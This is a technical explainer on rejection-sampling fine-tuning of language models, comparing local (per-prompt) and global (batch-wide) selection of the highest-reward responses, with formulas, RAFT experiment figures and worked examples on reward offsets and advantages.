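# Local and global ranking in best-of-sample fine-tuning: when rewards for different prompts can be compared

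## How a model is fine-tuned on its own best samples

In best-of-sample fine-tuning, developers have a language model generate many responses, score each one with a reward, discard the low-scoring ones and train the model further on the rest. Most of the literature calls this rejection sampling or rejection-sampling fine-tuning. "Best" can mean best among the responses to the same prompt or best in the whole batch. The second meaning makes sense only if scores for responses to different prompts can be compared.

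The method is widely used. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training models after their initial pre-training, names OpenAI's WebGPT and Meta's Llama 2 Chat among the projects that relied on it. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls it "a standard method for training LLM agents". However, according to Lambert, nobody has published a canonical implementation or a full explanation of why it works so well.

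### Prompts, responses and the policy

A prompt is the text that someone gives to a language model, such as a question, an instruction or a conversation so far. A response is the text that the model produces in return. The model writes it one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response:

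$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the set of parameters, the numbers in the network that training adjusts. Researchers call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, when they treat it as a distribution over responses to a prompt. Sampling from the policy twice with the same prompt usually gives two different responses, and a setting called the temperature controls how much they differ. Selection depends on this variety because identical samples would leave nothing to choose between.

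Supervised fine-tuning means further training on pairs of prompts and good responses. The developers adjust $\theta$ to raise the sum of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over all the pairs. Because each probability is conditioned on the prompt, the model learns to write the response but not the prompt. People can write the good responses, but this is slow and expensive. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write responses and do other labelling, and had some 13,000 training prompts for this stage. A tutorial, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), explains why a cheaper method can work. A half-trained model often answers badly, but a few of its many attempts at the same prompt may be good, and those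 few can serve as the training examples.

### The loop

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) gave this idea a form that later papers have adopted, in *RAFT* ("reward ranked fine-tuning"). In each round, the current policy writes $K$ responses to each prompt in a batch, and a reward function $r(x, y)$ scores each response $y$ to its prompt $x$. The developers keep the highest-scoring responses, discard the rest and fine-tune the policy on the ones they kept, with the usual supervised loss. The improved policy then writes the responses for the next round. The rounds continue until the average reward stops rising.

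The main experiment used LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that had first been fine-tuned on human-preferred responses from a public set of conversations. Each round used 2,048 prompts and kept one response to each. With 32 candidate responses per prompt, training converged after 10 to 12 rounds, which took about seven hours on eight graphics processors. The average reward on prompts held out from training rose from 0.772 to 2.294. The human-preferred responses in the dataset scored 1.873, so the model ended up scoring higher than the examples it had first learned from. However, the same reward model both selected the training data and scored the results, which biases the comparison in the method's favor.

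Best-of-$K$ means sampling $K$ responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. It works without any training, but then each query takes $K$ times as much compute to answer. Fine-tuning the model on the selected responses brings the quality of a single response closer to that of the best of $K$.

The loop is repeated, even though a single round with a very large $K$ would be simpler, because the benefit of a larger $K$ flattens quickly. Each new round starts from a better policy, so its best samples are better too. Dong and colleagues show that if all rewards lie in a range of width $B$, the expected reward of best-of-K exceeds the policy's average by at most $\sqrt{(B^2/2)\log K}$. Going from 8 samples to 32 quadruples the work of generation but raises this bound by only about 29%. In one set of their runs, the final rewards were 2.180, 2.251 and 2.329 for 8, 16 and 32 samples.

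Methods differ in which model they train on the selected samples. RAFT keeps training the current policy, while STaR, an earlier method for reasoning problems, restarts from the original pre-trained model in each round. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a vision-language model for agents that act in the physical world, places the procedure between two stages of reinforcement learning. The policy from the first stage generates four candidate solutions per query, and the developers train a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on those that pass the filter.

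People use this method alongside reinforcement learning because it is simple and stable. It is ordinary supervised training with few settings to tune, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy in response to both high and low rewards. Sampling and training are also separate, so developers can load one model at a time, while PPO typically holds four in memory. The simpler method need not give worse results. Seven experts compared responses to 100 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred RAFT's responses to those of one PPO-trained model by 66 to 14, and to those of another by 44 to 32; the rest were ties.

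### The objective

Both RAFT and reinforcement learning aim at the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\; r(x, y)\,\big]$$

The formula averages the reward over prompts drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and over the policy's responses to each prompt. The parameters $\theta$ appear only in the average over responses, because the prompts come from users or from the developers who assembled the dataset. Ouyang and colleagues describe their set-up as a "bandit environment", which presents a random customer prompt, takes one response, returns a reward and ends the episode. The response does not affect which prompt comes next.

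Suppose half of the prompts ask for capital cities and half ask for mathematical proofs, and the policy earns an average reward of 0.9 on the capitals and 0.2 on the proofs. Its expected reward is 0.55. Because the mix of prompts is fixed, the policy can raise that figure only by giving better answers, not by answering more questions about capitals. A reward of 0.5 is therefore well above the policy's average for a proof but well below its average for a capital city.

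Dong and colleagues consider the limiting case of a model flexible enough to do its best on every prompt at once. The ideal policy would then always give the highest-scoring response to each prompt, and each prompt would be a separate problem. Real models fall short of this because they use the same parameters for all prompts and train on a finite set of examples. The examples that developers include for one prompt therefore also affect how the model answers others.

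### Where the reward comes from

The formula takes $r(x, y)$ as given. In practice, developers get this reward from a model trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses, from a model trained on ratings of single responses, or from a fixed check of correctness.

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so the classic source of rewards for them is people's preferences between pairs of responses. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed people a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which summary was better. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons faster by asking labellers to rank four to nine responses to one prompt, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Both methods produce labels that consist of a prompt and two responses, one of them marked as preferred. These labels are noisy, and the InstructGPT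 labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

The developers then train a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. To connect the numbers with the labels they use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It makes the chance that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ depend on the difference between their scores:

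$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. If one response scores 3 and the other 2, the model therefore predicts that about 73 people in 100 would prefer the first. A gap of 2 gives about 0.88.

Training minimises the average of the following loss over all the labelled pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one:

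$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

With the scores at 3 and 2, the loss is about 0.31 if the labeller preferred the first response and about 1.31 if the labeller preferred the second. Training on each label raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected one's, with larger changes when the prediction was further from the label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as "logistic regression on reward differences" and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value. The loss uses only differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. For that reason, *HelpSteer2* (2024), which introduced a public dataset for training reward models, restricts comparison of such scores to responses to the same prompt.

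A reward model of this kind predicts human preferences imperfectly. The one in the RAFT experiment picked the human-preferred response in about 75% of held-out pairs. Stiennon and colleagues found that light training against their reward model improved the summaries, but with heavy training, human judges eventually rated them worse even though the predicted scores stayed high.

Labellers can instead grade each response on a fixed scale, say from 1 to 5, and the developers train the reward model to predict the grade. A 4 is meant to mean the same thing for every prompt, though labellers may not apply the scale that consistently. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compared the two approaches on the same base model. The best model trained on ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench and the best one trained only with a Bradley–Terry loss scored 92.7, which is practically a tie. But RewardBench measures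 how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses to the same prompt first, so it can't show whether a 4 on one prompt is worth a 4 on another.

The last source of reward is a program that checks responses to tasks with a right answer, so no model of human taste is needed. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran RAFT on mathematics problems with known answers, sampling four responses per problem and giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The average accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.6% to 52.3%. PPO reached 52.5%, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that also learns from wrong answers, reached 56.3%. RAFT improved faster at first, but GRPO later overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a rapid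 loss of variety in RAFT's responses, which left the policy with less to explore.

For software agents, the check is usually whether a proposed code change passes its tests. On hard tasks a large share of attempts fail, and Slinko and colleagues object that the usual procedure discards them all, including those that were partly right. A pass-or-fail check also produces ties. If three of four responses are correct, all three tie for best, and if none is correct, the highest-scoring response is wrong.

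However the responses are scored, someone has to choose which ones to train on. One round of the RAFT experiment produced 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, or 65,536 scored responses, of which 2,048 were used for training. Dong and colleagues took the top-scoring response to each prompt. Lambert lists a second option, which is to take the highest-scoring responses in the whole pool, so that some prompts can supply several responses and others none.

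## Local and global ranking defined

In both local and global ranking, developers select the training set from the pool of all scored responses. The two methods differ in which responses developers compare.

### The two rules

Under local ranking, developers compare each response only with other responses to the same prompt. With $b$ prompts and $K$ responses to each, they keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt, as in the RAFT experiment, and fine-tune the policy on those $b$ prompt–response pairs.

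Under global ranking, developers compare all the responses in the batch, whatever their prompts. The simplest form of the rule is:

1. Draw $b$ prompts.
2. Sample one response to each prompt and score it.
3. Sort the $b$ responses by score and keep the $b/K$ highest.
4. Fine-tune the policy on those $b/K$ pairs.

The retention rate is the fraction of the pool that developers keep for training. It is $1/K$ for both methods, because local ranking keeps $b$ responses out of $bK$ and global ranking keeps $b/K$ out of $b$. With the main RAFT experiment's 2,048 prompts and $K = 32$, this form of global ranking would keep only 64 training examples.

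To get 2,048 examples, as local ranking does, global ranking would need 65,536 prompts. Developers would generate and score the same number of responses as for local ranking, but they could run out of prompts. The experiment had 82,147 prompts after Dong and colleagues removed the longest ones. One round of global ranking at that scale would use about 80% of them, compared with 2.5% for a round of local ranking.

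The simplest global rule pools one response per prompt, so it uses the reward model only to compare responses to different prompts. But a reward model trained on labelled pairs has learned only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

### How many responses each prompt contributes

Global ranking works just as well with several responses per prompt. Suppose the pool holds $m_i$ responses to prompt $x_i$ and the developers want to keep $M$ responses in all. They sort the whole pool and take the top $M$, which amounts to choosing a threshold $\tau$ and keeping every response that scores above it. Prompt $x_i$ then contributes

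$$k_i = \#\{\,j : r(x_i, y_{ij}) > \tau\,\}$$

responses, where $y_{ij}$ is the $j$-th response to that prompt. This number can be anything from 0 to $m_i$, and the numbers for all prompts add up to $M$. (If several responses tie at the threshold, the developers need some way to choose among them, such as a random draw.)

A prompt always contributes its $k_i$ best responses, because if one response clears the threshold, every higher-scoring response to the same prompt does too. Local and global ranking therefore order the responses to a prompt in the same way and differ only in $k_i$. Local ranking fixes $k_i = 1$ for every prompt, whereas under global ranking $k_i$ depends on how the prompt's scores compare with those for other prompts.

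Developers can also choose a rule between the two, such as keeping the top two responses to each prompt, or taking the highest scores in the pool but no more than three from any one prompt. When the pool contains only one prompt, local and global ranking select the same responses. This was the case in one of RAFT's image experiments, where Dong and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion with one prompt per batch, such as "monet style cat", and a retention rate of 0.05.

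Global ranking doesn't require the whole pool to be available at once. Dong and colleagues also describe a version of RAFT for a fixed dataset of prompts and responses, which starts with a buffer of randomly chosen pairs. The algorithm then goes through further pairs in batches, and each pair with a higher reward than the lowest-scoring pair in the buffer replaces it. After each batch, the developers fine-tune the model on the buffer. The threshold for entry rises as the buffer fills with high-scoring pairs, and nothing in the procedure prevents a few prompts with generally high scores from taking most of the places.

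### What the policy learns to imitate

Fine-tuning moves the policy towards the distribution of the selected examples, and the two rules produce different distributions. Let $F_x(s)$ be the probability that a response to prompt $x$ scores at most $s$. If ties are rare enough to ignore, local ranking produces examples with the distribution

$$p_{\text{local}}(x, y) = \mathcal{D}(x)\; K\, F_x\big(r(x,y)\big)^{K-1}\; \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

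A response is the best of $K$ if the other $K-1$ all score lower, which happens with probability $F_x(r(x,y))^{K-1}$. The factor $K$ appears because any of the $K$ samples could be the best. Each prompt appears in the training set as often as the developers draw it from $\mathcal{D}$, so selection changes only the distribution of responses.

For global ranking with a large pool, the threshold $\tau$ settles at the score that a fraction $1/K$ of all responses exceed. The selected examples then have the distribution

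$$p_{\text{global}}(x, y) = K\, \mathcal{D}(x)\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \quad \text{if } r(x,y) > \tau, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Let $q(x)$ be the probability that a response to prompt $x$ scores above the threshold. The prompt's share of the training set is $K\,q(x)\,\mathcal{D}(x)$, which is larger than its share of the original prompts, $\mathcal{D}(x)$, whenever $q(x)$ exceeds $1/K$.

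The earlier example, with half of its prompts about capital cities and half about proofs, shows how large this shift can be. Suppose that the developers keep one response in five, and that 38% of the responses about capitals clear the threshold but only 2% of the proofs do. Together these make up the required 20%, but 95% of the training examples are about capitals. The expected reward that the developers want to raise still weights the two kinds of prompt equally.

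Within each prompt, global ranking also treats all responses above the threshold alike. If half of the responses to an easy prompt score above $\tau$, the policy learns to imitate all of that half, whereas local ranking with the same overall retention rate would keep only the few best. For a difficult prompt, global ranking can be more selective than local ranking, since only an exceptionally good response will score above a threshold based on the whole pool.

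### RAFT's change of rule

RAFT's main ranking rule has changed more than once. Dong and colleagues say they first ranked responses locally, following best-of-$K$ sampling, then switched to global ranking because they considered it more efficient. The April and May 2023 versions of the paper present global ranking as Algorithm 1. The listed settings for an experiment on movie reviews are a batch of 1,280 and a retention rate of 0.2, so each round kept 256 responses.

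Dong and colleagues already made an exception in May for the experiment on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations in which people marked the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. The reward model had learned from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so they judged local ranking "more appropriate" and used it, calling it Algorithm 2. In each round, they sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 prompts and kept the best response to each prompt.

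In that first HH-RLHF experiment, RAFT and PPO raised the mean reward by about the same amount. The starting model scored 2.781, two RAFT-trained models scored 3.451 and 3.458, and the PPO-trained model scored 3.448, with a margin of error of about 0.025 on each figure. The reward model was fairly weak, picking the preferred response in only about 68% of held-out pairs. Dong and colleagues also noticed that the training reward rose with the length of the responses. Under global ranking, a bias toward length could have favored prompts that call for long answers, whether or not the answers were good. Local ranking could still favor longer answers to each prompt, but it couldn't favor one prompt over another because it only compares answers to the same prompt.

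In the December 2023 version, local ranking is the main method and global ranking has moved to an appendix. There Dong and colleagues call comparing rewards across prompts "meaningless" for reward models of this kind. They still describe global ranking as more sample-efficient where such comparisons are meaningful, a claim that depends on how scores vary between prompts. In a footnote to the main text, they justify treating each prompt separately by noting that reward models are trained on comparisons within a prompt.

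The argument against global ranking was therefore much the same in May and in December. In May it justified an exception for one experiment. By December, HH-RLHF had become the main language-model experiment and local ranking the standard rule. The May experiment on HH-RLHF had already used local ranking, so the change is not evidence that global ranking had failed on that dataset.

RAFT's main result in the December paper, a mean reward of 2.294, also comes from local ranking. PPO reached 2.077 in one run and 2.16 in another, so RAFT leads by 0.22 or 0.13. Even with a gap of 0.22 between two responses to one prompt, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the higher-scoring response would be preferred only about 55% of the time.

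The averages allow a fair comparison between policies even if scores for different prompts are not comparable. Both policies answer the same test prompts, so adding an amount to every score for one prompt raises both averages equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged. The rewards in the May and December versions cannot be compared this way because they come from different reward models. Both starting models were fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B, and the lower starting reward in December (0.772, compared with 2.781 in May) does not mean that the later model was worse.

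LMFlow, a public fine-tuning package that includes RAFT, has code for both rules. Its documentation, OptimalScale's *lmflow.pipeline.raft_aligner*, lists the functions `_get_batch_dataset_top`, which takes a fraction `alpha` (default 0.2), and `_get_batch_dataset_local`, which takes a number `K` (default 8). These defaults match the retention rates in the movie-review and first HH-RLHF experiments. Both functions accept a reward model, so users must determine whether its scores are comparable across prompts.

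### Changes in the scores that do not affect the selection

Ranking depends only on the order of the scores, not the distances between them. Dong and colleagues count this as an advantage over PPO, whose performance is sensitive to the scale and variance of the rewards. The advantage is larger for local ranking than for global ranking, because local ranking depends only on the order of scores within each prompt.

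Suppose the developers replace every score $r(x, y)$ with

$$r'(x, y) = f_x\big(r(x, y)\big)$$

where each $f_x$ is an increasing function, possibly a different one for each prompt. If one response to a prompt scored higher than another before the change, it still does afterwards. Local ranking therefore selects exactly the same responses. The functions could add 5 to the scores for one prompt, double the scores for a second and compress those for a third into the range from 0 to 1.

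When developers transform the scores, global ranking is sure to select the same responses only if they apply the same increasing function to every score. Doubling every score in the pool leaves the ranking unchanged, but doubling the scores for only one prompt may move its responses above others that used to rank higher. The simplest harmful case is a prompt offset, which is the same amount added to the score of every response to one prompt. If prompt A has an offset of $c$, each response to A moves ahead of every response to another prompt that used to lead it by less than $c$.

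Local ranking gets this protection by ignoring how scores compare across prompts. If all 32 responses to one prompt are bad, it still adds one to the training set, and if all 32 responses to another are excellent, it discards 31. Global ranking can drop the first prompt and keep many responses to the second, but these choices are correct only if score levels reflect response quality.

The protection is also weaker when developers rank by something other than the reward alone. Dong and colleagues describe an option that subtracts a penalty for moving away from the initial model $\pi_0$:

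$$\tilde r(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The penalty grows when the current policy gives a response a much higher probability than the initial model did, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. A prompt offset still has no effect on local ranking, since it adds the same amount to all $K$ adjusted scores. But the scale of the rewards now matters, because doubling them with $\beta$ fixed halves the penalty's relative weight and can change which response comes first.

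### An example with two prompts

Suppose two prompts, A and B, have four responses each, and the true quality of every response is known on a common scale. The developers keep two of the eight responses, so the retention rate is 1/4.

| Prompt | True quality of the four responses |
|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 |
| B | 0.2, 0.3, 1.1, 1.5 |

Suppose first that the reward equals the true quality. Local ranking keeps the best response to each prompt, with quality 0.9 for A and 1.5 for B, for a mean of 1.2. Global ranking keeps the two best responses in the pool, with qualities 1.1 and 1.5, for a mean of 1.3. Both are responses to B, so the policy isn't trained on any response to A in this round.

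Suppose the reward model adds an offset of 3 to every score for A. The scores for A become 3.1, 3.4, 3.6 and 3.9, and those for B stay the same. The order within each prompt does not change, so a test that only compares responses to the same prompt would not detect any difference.

| Reward | Rule | True quality of the responses kept | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to true quality | Local | 0.9 (A), 1.5 (B) | 1.2 |
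| Equal to true quality | Global | 1.1 (B), 1.5 (B) | 1.3 |
| Offset of 3 on A | Local | 0.9 (A), 1.5 (B) | 1.2 |
| Offset of 3 on A | Global | 0.6 (A), 0.9 (A) | 0.75 |

Global ranking now takes both responses from A, and the mean quality falls to 0.75, while local ranking still gives 1.2. Picking two of the eight responses at random would give about 0.64 on average, so global ranking has lost most of the benefit of selection.

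A much smaller offset would do this. If the offset on A is below 0.2, global ranking still selects the two best responses. Between 0.2 and 0.9, it selects the same pair as local ranking. Above 0.9, A's second-best response ranks above B's best, and the mean quality drops to 0.75. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a difference of 0.9 between two responses to one prompt corresponds to a predicted preference of about 71%, which is not unusual. An offset in favor of B does no harm in this example because the two best responses both belong to B.

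The developers would have trouble noticing the error from the rewards. With the offset of 3, the two responses that global ranking keeps score 3.75 on average, compared with 2.7 for the two that local ranking keeps, although the responses that global ranking keeps have lower true quality.

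## What global ranking gains for the same number of samples

In the two-prompt example, global ranking raised the mean quality of the kept responses from 1.2 to 1.3 when the scores were accurate. Dong and colleagues ran no experiment to test their general claim that global ranking is more sample-efficient. Nobody appears to have since published a direct comparison of the two rules in best-of-sample fine-tuning with the same number of samples. The case for global ranking therefore rests on mathematics and experiments with related methods.

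Sample efficiency here means how much the policy improves for each response that developers generate and score, including those they discard. As the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out, selecting responses after generation can't recover the compute used to generate them. At the same retention rate, local and global ranking use the same amount of compute, so any difference in efficiency must come from which responses they select for training.

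### The highest mean score

Global ranking selects the $M$ highest-scoring responses in a pool. Their mean score is at least as high as that of any other $M$ responses from the same pool, including those that local ranking would select.

The gain in mean score can be small. Lambert works through an example with four responses to each of five prompts. The best responses to the five prompts score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.76. The five highest scores among all 20 responses are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.78. Global ranking changes only one selection, replacing the best response to the fifth prompt, which scores 0.6, with a second response to the third prompt, which scores 0.7.

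Global ranking keeps samples with a higher average score than local ranking does, even if all prompts are equally hard. Suppose the scores for every prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Local ranking keeps the highest of $K$ draws for each prompt, which averages 1.03 for $K = 4$, 1.42 for $K = 8$ and 2.07 for $K = 32$. Global ranking keeps the top $1/K$ of the distribution, which averages 1.27, 1.65 and 2.25 for the same values of $K$.

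The difference arises because some prompts happen to get better samples than others. The chance that all $K$ responses to a prompt miss the global threshold is $(1 - 1/K)^K$, or 32% for $K = 4$ and 36% for $K = 32$. So about a third of the responses that local ranking keeps are not in the top $1/K$ of the pool. Global ranking replaces them with second- and third-best responses from prompts that have more than one response above the threshold.

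To reach a mean score of 1.65, local ranking would need 12 or 13 samples per prompt, while global ranking needs 8 samples for each response it keeps. For a mean of 2.25, the figures are about 50 and 32. In this idealized case, global ranking gets the same mean score from roughly a third fewer samples, which is the best support for Dong and colleagues' claim.

### Scores and advantages

Because real prompts differ in how high their responses score, the mean score of the kept set poorly predicts what the policy will learn. In the earlier example, the policy's responses averaged 0.9 on questions about capital cities and 0.2 on proofs. Keeping a capital-city response that scores 0.9 instead of a proof that scores 0.6 gives the training set a higher mean, but the policy already writes capital-city responses that good, while the proof is far better than its usual one.

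These cases differ in advantage, which is a response's reward minus the policy's average reward on the same prompt. The answer about the capital has an advantage of 0, and the proof has an advantage of 0.4. For local ranking, *Llama 2* (2023) uses a similar measure, treating the gap between the highest and median rewards among the samples as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best one.

There is also a mathematical reason to look at advantages. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters $\theta$ raises the expected reward fastest. Xiong and colleagues give the standard formula:

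$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

For any one prompt, the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the policy's responses is zero, because $\pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta = \nabla \pi_\theta$ and the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. Subtracting the policy's average reward on each prompt therefore leaves $\nabla J$ unchanged, which means $\nabla J$ depends on the rewards only through the advantages.

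### A model with two sources of variation

A simple model shows how much advantage global ranking gives up when it picks prompts as well as responses. Let each score be the sum of a prompt effect and a response effect:

$$r(x, y) = \mu + a_x + e_{xy}, \qquad a_x \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, s\sigma^2), \quad e_{xy} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\, (1-s)\sigma^2\big)$$

All responses to prompt $x$ share the effect $a_x$, while $e_{xy}$ is the advantage of a single response $y$. The total variance is $\sigma^2$, and the between-prompt share $s$ is the fraction due to differences between prompts.

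Let $G_K$ be the mean of the top $1/K$ of a standard normal distribution, which gives the figures 1.27, 1.65 and 2.25 from above. The responses that global ranking keeps then score $G_K\sigma$ above the average of the pool. When two independent normal effects add up to a high total, each contributes on average in proportion to its variance. A fraction $s$ of the excess thus comes from the prompts and $1-s$ from the responses, so the mean advantage is $(1-s)\,G_K\,\sigma$. The standard deviation within a prompt is $\sigma\sqrt{1-s}$, and in these units the result is:

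$$\text{mean score above average} = \frac{G_K}{\sqrt{1-s}}, \qquad \text{mean advantage} = G_K\sqrt{1-s}$$

As $s$ grows, the mean score rises and the mean advantage falls. For $K = 8$, raising $s$ from 0 to 0.5 increases the mean score from 1.65 to 2.33 but reduces the mean advantage from 1.65 to 1.16. Developers who watch only the scores would think selection had improved.

The mean advantage of local ranking does not depend on $s$, because local ranking keeps one response to every prompt and the prompt effects average out. Global ranking has a lower mean advantage than local ranking once $s$ exceeds $1 - (L_K/G_K)^2$, where $L_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws.

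| $K$ | Local ranking, any $s$ | Global, $s = 0$ | Global, $s = 0.25$ | Global, $s = 0.5$ | Break-even $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.27 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.65 | 1.43 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 2.25 | 1.95 | 1.59 | 0.16 |

The entries are mean advantages in units of the within-prompt standard deviation. The break-even share falls as $K$ grows because the best of a large group is rarely a bad response, so global ranking has less to improve. All three break-even shares are lower than the 0.45 to 0.65 that *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured for eighteen scoring models on one set of human-rated responses.

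The model is only an illustration. It assumes normally distributed scores, a large pool and the same spread of scores on every prompt, and it counts a unit of advantage equally wherever it occurs. If some prompts have a wider spread than others, global ranking takes more of its responses from them, and those responses tend to have large advantages, which would raise the break-even share. Pass-or-fail rewards produce many ties, so they don't fit the model at all.

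The formula for the mean advantage gives the same loss of advantage whether the prompt effect is a real difference in quality or a spurious offset in the reward model. Accurate scores across prompts are therefore necessary for global ranking to find the best responses in the pool, but they don't guarantee that those responses are the most useful for training.

Developers could also rank the whole pool by advantage. In the model, this achieves $G_K$ at every value of $s$, so it keeps the gain from pooling and, like local ranking, is unaffected by differences between prompts. But they would have to estimate the policy's average reward on each prompt, which takes several responses per prompt, while the simplest form of global ranking draws only one.

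### Training on everything above a threshold

The same conclusion follows from the training step itself. Let $q_\theta(x)$ be the probability that the policy's response to prompt $x$ scores above the threshold $\tau$, and treat $\tau$ as fixed. Fine-tuning on the kept responses raises their log-probabilities. For fresh samples from the current policy, the expected gradient per sample is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x,y) > \tau]\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_y \mathbf{1}[r(x,y) > \tau]\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\nabla q_\theta(x)$$

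where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Global ranking thus pushes the policy towards a higher average probability of passing the threshold. It is the policy gradient for a reward of 1 above $\tau$ and 0 below it.

If every response to a prompt passes, $q_\theta(x) = 1$ and the expected gradient is zero. Each training example still makes one response more likely, but these updates cancel on average, so such a prompt can fill many places in the training set without improving the policy.

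For prompts between the extremes, let $g_+$ be the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over the responses that pass and $g_-$ the average over those that fail. Since the overall average is zero, $q\,g_+ + (1-q)\,g_- = 0$, and therefore

$$\nabla q_\theta(x) = q\,g_+ = q(1-q)\,(g_+ - g_-)$$

The factor $q(1-q)$ is largest when half of the responses pass. Dividing by $q$ gives the average contribution of each kept example, which is proportional to $1-q$. An example contributes a twentieth of the difference between $g_+$ and $g_-$ if 95% of the responses to its prompt pass, and nine tenths if 10% pass. Global ranking takes most of its examples from prompts where $q$ is high, where each example contributes least.

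Reinforcement learning researchers use the same factor to decide which prompts should get more samples. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) introduces Pilot-Commit, a procedure for pass-or-fail rewards. Developers first draw a few pilot responses to each prompt to estimate its success rate $p$. They then draw the remaining samples for prompts where the variance of the reward, $p(1-p)$, is high.

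Under local ranking, a response's weight depends on its rank among responses to the same prompt. A response that scores higher than a fraction $F$ of the policy's other responses to the prompt gets a weight of $K F^{K-1}$, which follows from the distribution in the previous section. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) uses this weight to train policies for best-of-$K$ sampling, and estimates $F$ from 25 responses to the same prompt. For $K = 8$, the best of the 25 would get a weight of about 6.1 and the middle one about 0.06. The paper rejects using a history of rewards shared across prompts, because a reward of 5.0 may be excellent for a hard prompt and mediocre for an easy one.

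These weights average 1 on every prompt, so no prompt drops out as long as its scores differ. But if all the responses to a prompt are excellent and their scores differ only because the reward model is noisy, local ranking still trains on the highest-scoring one as if it were better than the rest.

The derivation holds only for the first training step after sampling, because after that update the examples no longer come from the current policy. RAFT's language-model runs made two passes over each selected set. Training repeatedly on responses to a prompt the policy has already mastered can make those exact responses more likely and reduce variety.

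### Easy prompts in reinforcement learning experiments

In experiments on reasoning tasks, Xiong and colleagues varied which prompts they used in Reinforce, a basic policy-gradient method. Removing mastered prompts, those whose sampled responses were all correct, made little difference, as one would expect if they add mostly noise.

Removing the prompts whose responses were all wrong raised the reward a lot. The expected gradient is also zero for a problem that the policy never solves, so the noise from such prompts can be harmful. Xiong and colleagues suspect that this noise has high variance and misleads training. The size of the effect may not carry over to fine-tuning, which only imitates selected responses, whereas Reinforce pushes the policy away from wrong answers. Still, the result favors a rule that can leave out prompts with no good response.

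*ReNCE* (2026), which introduces another training method for reasoning, reports results that are less favorable to global ranking. Training worked significantly better when it used only prompts with at least half of the responses wrong than when it used every prompt with both correct and wrong responses. To save samples, the method also permanently removes prompts that the policy has mastered. Global ranking by correctness would instead fill the training set with problems that the policy usually solves.

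Choosing prompts this way doesn't always help. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) describes a test that used a forward pass over 24 candidate prompts to pick 8 to sample from, favoring those with a predicted success rate near one half. This helped two of six models, and both gains held up in repeat runs with new random seeds. Filtering only by the problems' labelled difficulty gained nothing. Dynamic sampling, which generates responses first and then discards uninformative groups, did worse at equal numbers of generated tokens because the discarded groups used up part of the budget.

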